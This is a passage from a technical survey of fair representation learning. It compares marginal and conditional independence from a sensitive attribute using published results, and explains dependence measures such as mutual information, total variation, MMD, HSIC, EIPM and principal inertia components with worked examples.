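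The team removed S mainly with fair normalizing flows, invertible networks that reshape each group's data until the groups overlap. They trained 1,800 models on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays. For the main comparison, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, which widened the base-rate gap in the Dutch data from 0.30 to 0.42.

Each cell below gives the results for an ordinary network, marginal removal and conditional removal, in that order. Both kinds of removal are at full or nearly full strength. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The equalised-odds gap measures how much true and false positive rates differ between groups. The calibration gap measures how much the average error in predicted risk differs between groups.

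| Data | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American census | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.23 / 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.44 / 0.23 |
| Communities | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.55 / 0.29 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.09 |
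| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.24 / 0.20 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.05 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data. Marginal removal almost eliminated the parity gap, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The deleted cases do not explain these changes, because marginal removal at the natural base rates still left an equalised-odds gap of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.71.

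Parity itself accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. When the team aligned only the final risk score on the Dutch data, instead of the whole representation, they got the same parity with an AUROC of 0.81. The further drop to 0.71 comes from protecting every possible use of the representation, together with any loss that a better encoder could avoid. *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) analyses the first of these losses, which is the cost of mistrust from the loan example. McNamara's thesis gives a formula showing that it is zero if the encoder merges only people whom the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness would treat alike.

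Marginal removal widened the equalised-odds gap on four datasets but narrowed it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, where the ordinary network's error rates already differed noticeably between groups. The result also depends on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. The table uses the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the gap widens on only one of the five tabular datasets, the Dutch data. Parikh and colleagues point out that on three of the other four, the cleaned model predicts few positives for anyone at that threshold, which shrinks every gap without improving the predictions.

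Conditional removal kept AUROC within 0.03 of the ordinary network and reduced the equalised-odds gap on six of the seven tasks. The exception was the communities data, which had fewer than 80 test cases for one combination of group and label. Some of the tabular results need checking, though. For conditional removal on the American census, a run-by-run listing in the paper's appendix shows an equalised-odds gap of 0.41 to 0.48, while the summary shows 0.08. For the Dutch census, the listing shows a gap of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly larger than the ordinary network's. The X-ray results have no such discrepancy.

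### What happens to calibration

A risk score is calibrated for a group if 70% of members with a score of 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other score. The average score in a calibrated group therefore equals its base rate. Marginal independence forces the groups' average scores to be equal, so if their base rates differ, at least one group's scores must be wrong on average, and the calibration gap equals the base-rate gap. In the Dutch data, the base-rate gap was 0.42 and the measured calibration gap was 0.44. The cleaned model overestimated women's chances of a high-level occupation by 0.22 on average and underestimated men's by the same amount.

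Conditional independence also disturbs calibration unless the predictions are perfect. Suppose that, in each of two groups, half of the people with Y=1 and a tenth of the people with Y=0 receive a certain code. If the base rate is 0.1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, then 36% of the people with this code have Y=1 in the first group and 83% in the second. A recipient who sees only the code cannot tell which figure applies.

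Conditional removal can also hide differences within a label. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. To make the codes of sick patients match across groups, the encoder must give the same code to patients with different degrees of illness. This removes information about severity that a doctor may need, even though the yes-or-no diagnosis satisfies equalised odds.

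### When base rates change

A base rate can change after training, for example when doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria that suit one group better. Such a change usually breaks marginal independence. Conditional independence still holds as long as the features of people with a given label and group keep the same distribution, because it does not depend on how many people have each label.

In the running example, suppose the base rate for S=1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, making the two groups' base rates equal. Of the people with S=1 who will not repay, 60% have a score of 2, so 54% of the whole group now has that score, compared with 30% of the other group. The code that records whether the score is 2 was independent of S before this change, but now allows a parity gap of 0.24.

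Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional removal, the equalised-odds gap stayed small (0.05 to 0.03), while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as the formula for equalised odds predicts.

### Whether removal can make predictions better

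Some researchers remove S hoping to improve predictions for a disadvantaged group, rather than to equalize rates. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that removing S cannot improve these predictions when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data.

Their proof concerns two properties that removal should have. Removal is effective if it takes out information about S that an ordinary network would have kept. An ideal network keeps only what helps it predict Y, so removal can be effective only if features related to S help predict Y in the training data. Removal is harmless if the cleaned representation predicts Y in the test data as well as the full input does, which requires that those same features do not help there. If the training and test data share a distribution, these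 requirements contradict each other, so removal cannot be both effective and harmless.

The proof assumes an ideal network, but real networks also keep information that the task doesn't require. In the X-ray study, a probe could predict sex from the ordinary network's representation with an AUROC of 0.98. Conditional removal lowered this to about 0.6 and reduced diagnostic AUROC by roughly 0.01. It narrowed the gaps between the sexes but did not improve diagnosis overall. A gap can also narrow because the better-served group does worse, which fairness researchers call levelling down.

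Removal could in principle improve predictions if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model will be used. Jones and colleagues distinguish three such biases:

- presentation bias, where the same condition looks different in the two groups;
- prevalence bias, where the condition is more common in one group;
- annotation bias, where the people who label the data apply different standards to the two groups.

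Jones and colleagues tested all three biases in 660 training runs on five sets of medical images, covering eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. In the training data, they corrupted one group's images, dropped some of its cases or corrupted its labels, then tested on unaltered data. Adversarial removal improved accuracy for the affected group only under presentation bias, and only where a classifier could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little under the other two biases. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. They suggest that in those images the features that reveal the group are entangled with those that reveal the disease, so an encoder cannot remove one without damaging the other.

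### Biased labels as a reason for parity

The arguments against parity so far assume that the recorded label is correct. Equalised odds compares error rates among people with the same label, and the base-rate bound counts any disagreement with the label as an error. If the labels are biased, both give misleading results.

Suppose that half of each group would repay, but only one in five of the good borrowers with S=0 is recorded as good. The recorded base rates are then 0.1 for S=0 and 0.5 for the other group, as in the running example. A lender who reproduces the records satisfies equalised odds and makes no errors when measured against them, yet refuses 80% of the people with S=0 who would repay. A lender who approves half of each group could be right about everyone, but would have an error rate of 0.4 for S=0 when measured against the records.

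McNamara makes this case for parity in criminal justice. If police watch some populations more closely, the records exaggerate how often those people reoffend. McNamara also considers accurate records that reflect long-term disadvantage, where decisions that satisfy equalised odds could justify locking up more people from the disadvantaged group and so deepen the disadvantage. The usual objection, that a perfectly accurate prediction should not count as unfair, has little force when the labels are wrong. If the labels are accurate, the dispute is about whether decision-makers should reduce an existing inequality, which measurement cannot settle.

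Biased labels can damage ordinary classifiers. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this by changing positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the COMPAS data. The balanced accuracy of logistic regression (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) stayed about the same with 20% of those labels changed, but fell from 0.67 to 0.58 with 80% changed and to 0.55 with all of them changed.

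It is less clear that removing S repairs the damage. Parity equalizes a lender's approval rates across groups, but does not identify the people whose labels are wrong. This may be why Jones and colleagues found little benefit under annotation bias. Biased labels are therefore a reason to want equal approval rates, but not to expect more accurate decisions. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) addresses the labels more directly by trying to predict the unbiased labels from biased training data.

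### Removing only part of the dependence

Weaker marginal removal can sometimes bring a model closer to equalised odds than full removal. In the edema task, the ordinary network had a parity gap of 0.15 although the base rates differed by only 0.10, so its predictions exaggerated the difference between the sexes. Marginal removal at about half strength cut the parity gap to 0.07 and the equalised-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02. Nearly full strength cut the parity gap to 0.01, but the equalised-odds gap rose again to 0.05. The cardiomegaly results were similar, with equalised-odds gaps of 0.09 without removal, 0.01 at about half strength and 0.05 at nearly full strength. In both tasks, half-strength marginal removal came about as close to equalised odds as conditional removal at nearly full strength.

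A likely explanation is that equalised odds requires a particular parity gap, equal to the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Removing some of the dependence brings an exaggerated gap down towards this level, and removing the rest pushes it below. The Dutch network had little excess to remove, since its parity gap of 0.30 was already close to the 0.27 that conditional removal produced. But the right parity gap does not guarantee equalised odds, and on the American census marginal removal left a larger equalised-odds gap than the ordinary network had, at every strength of removal. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reported benefits from removal because their methods left much of the information in place.

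### A rule for choosing

Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer marginal to conditional independence. This is reasonable for a single prediction task with trustworthy labels and unequal base rates, but other purposes call for a different choice.

1. **To hide S, or to serve tasks that nobody can list in advance, require marginal independence.** Conditional independence lets a recipient learn about S through Y, and its guarantee covers only the label used to build the code. A credit bureau that has no repayment records cannot enforce it at all.
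2. **For one known task with labels that are equally reliable in every group, require conditional independence.** If the base rates are equal, this gives parity as well. There must be enough people with each combination of group and label, since conditional independence is, as *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) puts it, "considerably harder to measure". If recipients will read the output as a probability, someone must also check its calibration in each group.
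3. **If the labels are biased against a group, or if equal approval rates are themselves the goal, require marginal independence.** The base-rate gap gives the minimum error measured against the recorded labels. Letting the encoder use S can bring the actual error closer to that minimum.
4. **If one trusted party makes a single kind of decision, adjust the decision thresholds instead.** Equal approval rates or equal error rates at one threshold do not require the whole representation to be independent of S.

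How strongly to remove S is a separate choice from which independence to require. Unless the purpose is to hide S completely, comparing each group's error rates at several strengths is worthwhile, because the strongest setting may raise them for every group.

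## Choosing a measure of dependence

Marginal and conditional independence either hold or fail, so a designer comparing encoders that don't fully satisfy them needs a measure that is zero under independence and positive otherwise. The choice matters because a small value of some measures limits how much any recipient's decisions can depend on the sensitive attribute, but others give this guarantee only for recipients whose rules change gradually with Z.

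Below, P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of Z when S=0 and S=1. The example values use the raw scores, so Z = X. The definitions are for marginal independence. For conditional independence, the same formulas apply within each group of people who share a task label.

### Mutual information

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of S and Z with the one they would have if they were independent:

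$$I(S;Z)=\sum_{s,z}p(s,z)\log_2\frac{p(s,z)}{p(s)\,p(z)}.$$

In the example, a recipient starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about S. Seeing a score of 1 leaves 0.81 bits, a score of 2 leaves 1 bit and a score of 3 leaves 0.65 bits. These scores have frequencies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.820 bits and the score reveals 0.180 bits about S.

If the mutual information I(S;Z) is small, every decision rule based on Z has a small parity gap. For two groups of equal size, Pinsker's inequality implies that the gap is at most √(2·I(S;Z)), with the information in nats. Because of the square root, even 0.01 bits of information allows a gap of up to 0.12.

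Mutual information is easy to estimate when Z has only a few codes, because counting people gives every probability in the formula. The estimate is slightly too high on average, by about 0.014 bits for 100 people, three codes and two groups of equal size with the same true distribution of codes. Estimation is much harder when Z consists of many continuous features. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) point out in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is used to define mutual information, can converge arbitrarily slowly. This is why the variational methods described earlier minimise a bound instead.

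### Total variation and the best guess of S

Total variation adds up the differences between the two groups' probabilities and halves the sum:

$$TV(P_0,P_1)=\tfrac12\sum_z|P_0(z)-P_1(z)|=\tfrac12(0.4+0+0.4)=0.4.$$

With equal groups, total variation also determines the accuracy of the best guess of S:

$$\tfrac12\sum_z\max\{P_0(z),P_1(z)\}=\tfrac12(1+TV)=0.7.$$

Total variation equals the upper bound on the parity gap that McNamara and colleagues derived from the best guess of the sensitive attribute. Madras and colleagues prove the same bound from an adversary's score, provided the adversary is optimal.

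*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) uses total variation as its measure of unfairness. Limiting marginal total variation does not guarantee small equalised-odds gaps, although the paper states that a limit on total variation also bounds equalised odds. The code that records whether the score is 2 has a marginal total variation of zero but allows the unequal false positive rates described earlier. Limiting that gap requires limiting the total variation among people who will not repay, which is 0.27 for this code.

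Total variation can be estimated by counting how often each code occurs, but only if the representation takes a small number of discrete values. Two samples of continuous values almost never share a point, so the counts give a total variation of 1 even if both samples come from the same distribution. Testers can instead estimate total variation from the accuracy of a probe, a classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, but an imperfect probe underestimates it.

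### Integral probability metrics

Total variation is also the largest difference between the groups' average values of f, where f is any function with values between 0 and 1. Limiting f in other ways gives a whole family of measures, the integral probability metrics (IPMs):

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P_0,P_1)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_{P_0}f(Z)-\mathbb E_{P_1}f(Z)\big|.$$

The function that achieves the largest difference is called the witness function. Three choices of the class 𝓕 give these results in the example:

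| Measure | Functions in the class | Witness at scores 1, 2, 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Values between 0 and 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | Slope of at most 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), identity kernel | Squared values add up to at most 1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.57 |

(Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the functions for total variation range from −1 to 1, which doubles its value to 0.8. The match with the Wasserstein distance is a coincidence.)

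The Wasserstein distance is also the least average distance that probability must move to turn P₀ into P₁. Here, the minimum is reached by moving 0.4 of the probability from score 1 to score 3, which gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. For a single feature, the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative distributions, which again gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With several features, estimating it from samples requires solving a linear program.

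MMD uses a kernel k(z,z′), a measure of how similar two codes are. The identity kernel is 1 for equal codes and 0 otherwise. The Gaussian kernel, which is common for continuous codes, falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as codes move apart. Each kernel defines a space of functions with a norm that measures their size and roughness, and MMD allows functions with a norm of at most 1. Its square has a closed form:

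$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(Z_0,Z_0')+\mathbb E\,k(Z_1,Z_1')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(Z_0,Z_1),$$

where Z₀ and Z₀′ are independent draws from P₀, and Z₁ and Z₁′ from P₁. In the example this is 0.46 + 0.38 − 0.52 = 0.32. Averages over pairs of people estimate each term.

An IPM limits the parity gap of any recipient whose rule belongs to its function class. In *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that a large class covers more recipients, but searching it takes more computation and makes the learned model more variable. They propose a very small class, in which each function is a single logistic unit applied to Z. Its IPM is still zero only when the two distributions are equal, and they prove that a small value also limits unfairness for several larger classes of prediction models.

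Guarantees based on the Wasserstein distance usually concern average outputs, which may not match approval rates. If an encoder divides every score by 1,000, the distance between the groups falls from 0.8 to 0.0008, although the codes contain the same information as the scores. A lender who approves everyone with a code above 0.0025 still approves 10% of one group and 50% of the other. The guarantee does not cover this rule because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, where it has no finite slope.

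### From witness functions to HSIC

MMD compares two groups. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) applies the same idea to the dependence between any two variables, so S can have many values. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) builds HSIC up from ordinary covariance.

The cross-covariance matrix of two numerical vectors Z and S holds the covariance of every feature of Z with every feature of S. Its largest singular value is the largest possible covariance between a projection of Z onto one direction and a projection of S onto another. The sum of its squared singular values measures linear dependence but can miss other kinds. For example, if everyone with S=1 scores 2, and people with S=0 score 1 or 3 with equal chance, the covariance is zero although the score reveals S exactly.

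HSIC replaces the directions with witness functions f(Z) and g(S), which can be nonlinear. The pairs are again chosen for large covariance. Their covariances are the singular values of the cross-covariance operator, and HSIC is the sum of the squares of these values. For the three scores with identity kernels, the best pair has f equal to 0.71, 0 and −0.71 at the three scores, and g equal to 0.71 for S=0 and −0.71 for S=1. The covariance of this pair, 0.2, is the only non-zero singular value, so HSIC is 0.2² = 0.04.

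Nobody has to search for these functions, because kernels give the sum directly. For n people, let K be the table of similarities between their codes and L the table of similarities between their values of S. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

Multiplying a table by H on both sides subtracts its row and column averages. The trace then multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the products. The result is large when people with similar codes also tend to have similar values of S.

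In the example, two people drawn at random have the same score with probability 0.34 and the same S with probability 0.5. If the score were independent of S, they would match on both with probability 0.17. They actually match on both with probability 0.21, which is 0.04 higher.

The unit limit on the norms of f and g is essential with finite samples. Suppose 100 people have distinct codes and a coin toss decided each person's S. A function that spikes to 1 at the code of every person with S=1, and is 0 elsewhere, matches S perfectly in this sample even though Z and S are independent. Such spikes have a large norm under a smooth kernel, so the limit keeps them from dominating the estimate. But the limit also makes HSIC less sensitive to real dependence that varies sharply. If an encoder stored S in the sixth decimal place of Z, HSIC with a wide Gaussian kernel would be close to zero, but a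 recipient could still read S from the code.

HSIC also depends on the sizes of the groups. For two groups with shares π₀ and π₁ and an identity kernel on S,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=2\,\pi_0^2\,\pi_1^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

When the groups are equal in size, the factor in front of MMD² is 0.125, which again gives an HSIC of 0.125 × 0.32 = 0.04. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the factor is 0.0045, so the same difference between the groups produces an HSIC about 28 times smaller. A threshold that works on balanced data can therefore be far too high when one group is a small minority.

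### The measures agree at zero and disagree elsewhere

Mutual information, total variation and the Wasserstein distance are zero exactly when Z is independent of S. The same is true of MMD and HSIC if their kernels are characteristic, meaning that they distinguish any two different distributions. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, as is the identity kernel on a finite set of codes, but a linear kernel is not because it compares only averages. Maximal correlation, the largest correlation between any function of S and any function of Z, is also zero only under independence. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) uses it to limit an attacker's advantage in guessing.

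When dependence is not zero, the measures can rank two encoders in opposite orders. For example, encoder A might release the full score for a random half of people, while encoder B releases only whether the score is 1, for a random 60% of people. Both release a blank for everyone else.

| Measure | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder that leaks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, bits | 0.090 | 0.075 | A |
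| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.24 | B |
| Accuracy of the best guess | 0.60 | 0.62 | B |
| HSIC, identity kernels | 0.010 | 0.014 | B |

Encoder A sometimes reveals a score of 3, which gives S=1 a probability of 83%. Encoder B never allows a guess with more than 75% confidence, but more recipients learn something useful about S from it. Mutual information puts extra weight on confident guesses, whereas total variation depends only on how often the best guess is right. Total variation is therefore the natural measure for a regulator who wants to cap differences in approval rates. Mutual information is better for a privacy officer whose main concern is recipients inferring S with high confidence.

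MMD can even fall while S becomes easier to guess. In one test case, Sriperumbudur and colleagues compare two normal distributions whose averages differ by 1 in every feature, with a variance of 2. Their formula for a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives an MMD of 0.29 for one feature and 0.02 for ten, but the accuracy of the best guess of S rises from 64% to 87%. With ten features, most pairs of people are so far apart that the kernel gives them a similarity near zero, whether or not they belong to the same group. A wider kernel reduces this problem, so an MMD or HSIC value means little unless the kernel and its width are known.

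### How many people each estimate needs

The error in estimating MMD from n people shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes about four times as many people. For the Wasserstein distance, Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/d) on bounded convex sets when the number of features, d, is above 2. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many people when Z has ten features.

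MMD still has problems in high dimensions, despite its better rate. In simulations with 250 people per group, the estimates of both measures were noticeably biased when Z had many features. The true MMD can also be tiny in that setting, as in the example of the normal distributions, so a given error matters more.

The Wasserstein distance has an advantage over total variation when the groups do not overlap. Total variation is then 1 however far apart the groups are, so it does not change when an encoder moves them slightly closer. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the groups approach each other.

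### Continuous attributes such as age

When S is age in days, few people share a value of S, so there are no groups to compare. The usual workaround is to sort people into bins, such as above and below the median age. But making two bins look alike can leave large differences within each bin. An encoder could match people under 40 with people over 40 on average and still separate 20-year-olds from 35-year-olds.

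Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, avoid bins by comparing the codes at each value of S with the codes of the whole population. Their measure, the expectation of integral probability metrics (EIPM), is the average of these distances:

$$\mathrm{EIPM}(Z;S)=\mathbb E_S\big[d_{\mathcal F}(P_{Z\mid S},P_Z)\big].$$

For two groups of equal size, this is half the ordinary IPM, because the whole population's distribution is the average of theirs. In the example, it would be 0.4 with Wasserstein distance.

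The matching measure for predictions is generalised demographic parity. It takes the difference between the average prediction at each age and the overall average prediction, then averages its absolute size over ages. Kong and colleagues prove that, for every prediction model in a given class,

$$\text{generalised parity gap}\le \mathrm{EIPM}+2\kappa,$$

where κ is the largest distance from any model in that class to the nearest function in 𝓕. If 𝓕 contains all the models, κ is zero.

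Kong and colleagues estimate EIPM by taking each person in turn and giving everyone else a weight that falls as the difference in age grows. The weighted codes stand in for the codes of people of that exact age, and the estimator compares them with the unweighted codes. The estimate is the average over all n people. Because this requires n comparisons, they use MMD, which has a closed form. They cannot simply substitute the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two samples contain the same codes with different weights, so the divergence between them would depend only on the weights.

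The smoothing applies only to S, so the estimator's rate of convergence does not depend on the number of features in Z. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall, and with the best bandwidth the error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/5), apart from factors that depend on the class of functions. Halving the error takes nearly six times as many people, compared with four times as many for ordinary MMD.

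Kong and colleagues' conclusion that smoothing beats binning holds only with a well-chosen bandwidth. In simulations with 100 people and three encoders, the typical error with smoothing was 0.018 to 0.027 at the best bandwidth and 0.041 to 0.058 at the narrowest. With two bins, always the best number, it was 0.034 to 0.040. In their tests on real datasets, Kong and colleagues choose the bandwidth on separate validation data.

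One of those tests involved predicting crime rates in American communities, with the Black share of the population as S. The table gives the average error and two measures of the remaining dependence between the predictions and S.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Maximal correlation | Mutual information, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.096 | 0.569 | 0.346 |
| Adversary that predicts S | 0.149 | 0.384 | 0.226 |
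| MMD, two bins split at the mean | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.053 |
| EIPM with MMD | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.022 |

At the same prediction error, EIPM left less dependence than the other two methods, although its error was still about half again as high as with no removal. The improvement over two-bin MMD is modest when dependence is measured by maximal correlation, and each test set had only about 200 communities. Using more bins did not eliminate MMD's disadvantage. Kong and colleagues did not compare EIPM with HSIC, which also accepts a continuous S without bins, so their results do not show which works better.

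The EIPM estimator handles only one continuous attribute at a time, and with MMD the guarantee covers only smooth prediction models. EIPM is also an average over people, so it can be low even when people of rare ages are harmed. If the codes identify the oldest 1% of people perfectly and reveal nothing about anyone else's age, the EIPM based on total variation is only 0.02.

### Comparing the measures

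If a representation uses only a few discrete codes, total variation and mutual information take little compute to calculate directly and give the strongest guarantees. MMD and HSIC are easier to estimate and minimise for codes with many continuous features, but their guarantees are weaker, so it is more important to test the finished representation separately.

| Measure | What a small value guarantees | Sample cost | Ease of optimisation | Type of S |
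|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Small parity gap for every rule, through a square-root bound | Low for few codes, high for many continuous features | Usually needs a variational bound | Discrete; continuous is possible but harder |
| Total variation | Direct cap on every rule's parity gap and on guessing accuracy | Low for few codes; counting fails for continuous codes | Usually needs an adversary; no signal when groups do not overlap | Discrete |
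| MMD | Small gap in average output for smooth rules | Error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension | Easy, closed form; kernel width matters | Discrete |
| HSIC | Small covariance between smooth functions of Z and of S | Error shrinks like 1/√n | Easy, closed form; needs two n × n tables | Discrete or continuous |
| Wasserstein distance | Gap in average output of at most the distance times the rule's steepest slope | Low for one feature, very high for many | Linear program or adversary; works without overlap | Discrete |
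| EIPM with MMD | Small average gap across values of S for smooth rules | Error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/5) | Closed form; needs a good bandwidth | One continuous attribute |

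## Principal inertia components: what can be released without leaking

Each measure so far summarizes the dependence between two variables as one number. Principal inertia components (PICs) split that dependence into separate parts and identify the features of the data that carry each part. An encoder can then release the features that reveal little about S and withhold the rest. The PICs also determine whether any useful release can hide S completely.

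### From a probability table to its components

Calmon and colleagues define the PICs for any two variables. For S and X, the calculation starts by dividing each joint probability by the square root of the product of the two separate probabilities:

$$Q_{s,x}=\frac{P(s,x)}{\sqrt{P(s)\,P(x)}}.$$

In the three-score example, the entry for S=0 and X=1 is 0.30/√(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.671. The whole matrix is

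| | X=1 | X=2 | X=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S=0 | 0.671 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| S=1 | 0.224 | 0.387 | 0.645 |

The singular values of this matrix are 1 and 0.483. The largest is always 1, even for independent variables, so we drop it. The squares of the others are the PICs. This example has only one, 0.483² = 0.233. In general, the number of PICs is one less than the number of values of S or of X, whichever is smaller. The square root of the largest PIC is the maximal correlation, here 0.483.

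Each PIC comes with a pair of principal functions, one for each variable. Suppose one person sees only S and another sees only the score. Each writes down a number, using a rule agreed in advance that gives an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they want their numbers to correlate as strongly as possible. The best rules are the first pair of principal functions. In the example, the first person writes −1 for S=0 and 1 for S=1, the second writes −1.04, 0 or 1.38 for a score of 1, 2 or 3, and their numbers have a correlation of 0.483. If both variables had more values, a second pair of rules would give the highest correlation possible for numbers uncorrelated with those from the first pair, and so on.

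The principal functions are also the features that a recipient can predict best. The best prediction of the first person's number from the score has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.233 = 0.767, compared with 1 for always answering 0. More generally, take any feature of the hidden variable with average 0 and variance 1, and let cᵢ be its correlation with the i-th principal function. If the PICs are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the smallest possible error in predicting the feature is

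$$1-\sum_i c_i^2\,\lambda_i.$$

A feature is therefore hard to infer if it correlates mainly with principal functions whose PICs are small.

The word "inertia" comes from mechanics, where it describes how far weights lie from their centre. In the example, the chance that S=1 is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.83, depending on the score. If weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (the frequencies of the scores) are placed at those points on a line, their variance around the centre is 0.058. Dividing this by the variance of S, 0.25, gives 0.233 again.

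### A limit on guessing

An attacker's advantage is the gain in accuracy from seeing Z, compared with always guessing the most common value of S. Calmon and colleagues prove that

$$\text{advantage}\le\rho\,\sqrt{1-\textstyle\sum_s P(s)^2}\le\rho,$$

where ρ is the maximal correlation between S and Z.

Let q(s) be the probability that the attacker guesses s. Because the attacker works only from Z, no function of the guess can have a correlation above ρ with a function of S. The probability that S and the guess both equal s therefore exceeds P(s)q(s) by at most ρ times the product of two standard deviations, those of the indicators of S = s and of the guess being s. Summed over s, the products P(s)q(s) are at most the frequency of the most common value, which is the accuracy of guessing without Z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excesses sum to at most ρ√(1−ΣP(s)²)·√(1−Σq(s)²). The last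 factor is at most 1, so Z raises the attacker's best accuracy by at most ρ√(1−ΣP(s)²).

If the encoder releases the raw scores, the bound is 0.483 × √0.5 = 0.34, while the true advantage is 0.2. A tighter version of the bound, which applies when the values are equally common, gives 0.24.

The limit ρ also applies to guesses about any function of S, because any function of that function is also a function of S. If S is a person's exact income, the same ρ limits an attacker's advantage in guessing the person's tax bracket, or whether the income is above any given threshold, even if nobody listed these questions in advance.

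For fairness, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* provides a useful identity. For a binary S and a yes-or-no decision, the parity gap equals the size of the covariance between the decision and S, divided by the variance of S. Since a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, it follows that

$$\text{parity gap}\le\rho\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat Y)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}.$$

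For two groups of equal size, the parity gap is therefore at most the maximal correlation ρ. The raw scores allow a gap of 0.4, below the limit of 0.483. The limit is weaker when one group is small. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a maximal correlation of 0.1 still allows a parity gap of up to 0.23.

### When a release can hide S completely

Calmon and colleagues prove that an encoder can release some information about X that is independent of S if and only if X has more possible values than S or the smallest PIC of S and X is zero. The theorem assumes that both variables have finitely many values.

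Both cases depend on whether there is a function f of X, not zero everywhere, that averages to zero in every group:

$$\sum_x f(x)\,P(x\mid S=s)=0\quad\text{for every } s.$$

This system has one equation for each value of S and one unknown for each value of X. If there are more unknowns than equations, it always has a non-zero solution. Otherwise, the smallest PIC is the lowest mean square that the group averages can have among functions of X with overall average 0 and variance 1, so the system has a non-zero solution exactly when the smallest PIC is zero.

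Suppose that such an f exists. The encoder tosses a weighted coin for each person, with

$$P(\text{heads}\mid x)=\frac12+\frac{f(x)}{2\max|f|}.$$

The average of f is zero within each group, so the chance of heads in each group is one half. The result is independent of S but still depends on X, because f is not constant.

Conversely, suppose some release Z is independent of S but depends on X. Then some code z is more likely for some values of X than for others. Let f(x) = P(z|x) − P(z). Its average in group s is P(z|S=s) − P(z), which is zero because Z is independent of S. So f is a non-zero solution, which completes the proof.

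In the example, the two equations are

$$0.6f(1)+0.3f(2)+0.1f(3)=0,\qquad 0.2f(1)+0.3f(2)+0.5f(3)=0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f(1) = f(3), and the solution, up to scale, is f(1) = f(3) = −3/7 and f(2) = 1. Everyone with a score of 2 gets heads, and everyone else gets heads with probability 2/7. Half of each group gets heads, and the release carries 0.396 bits about X.

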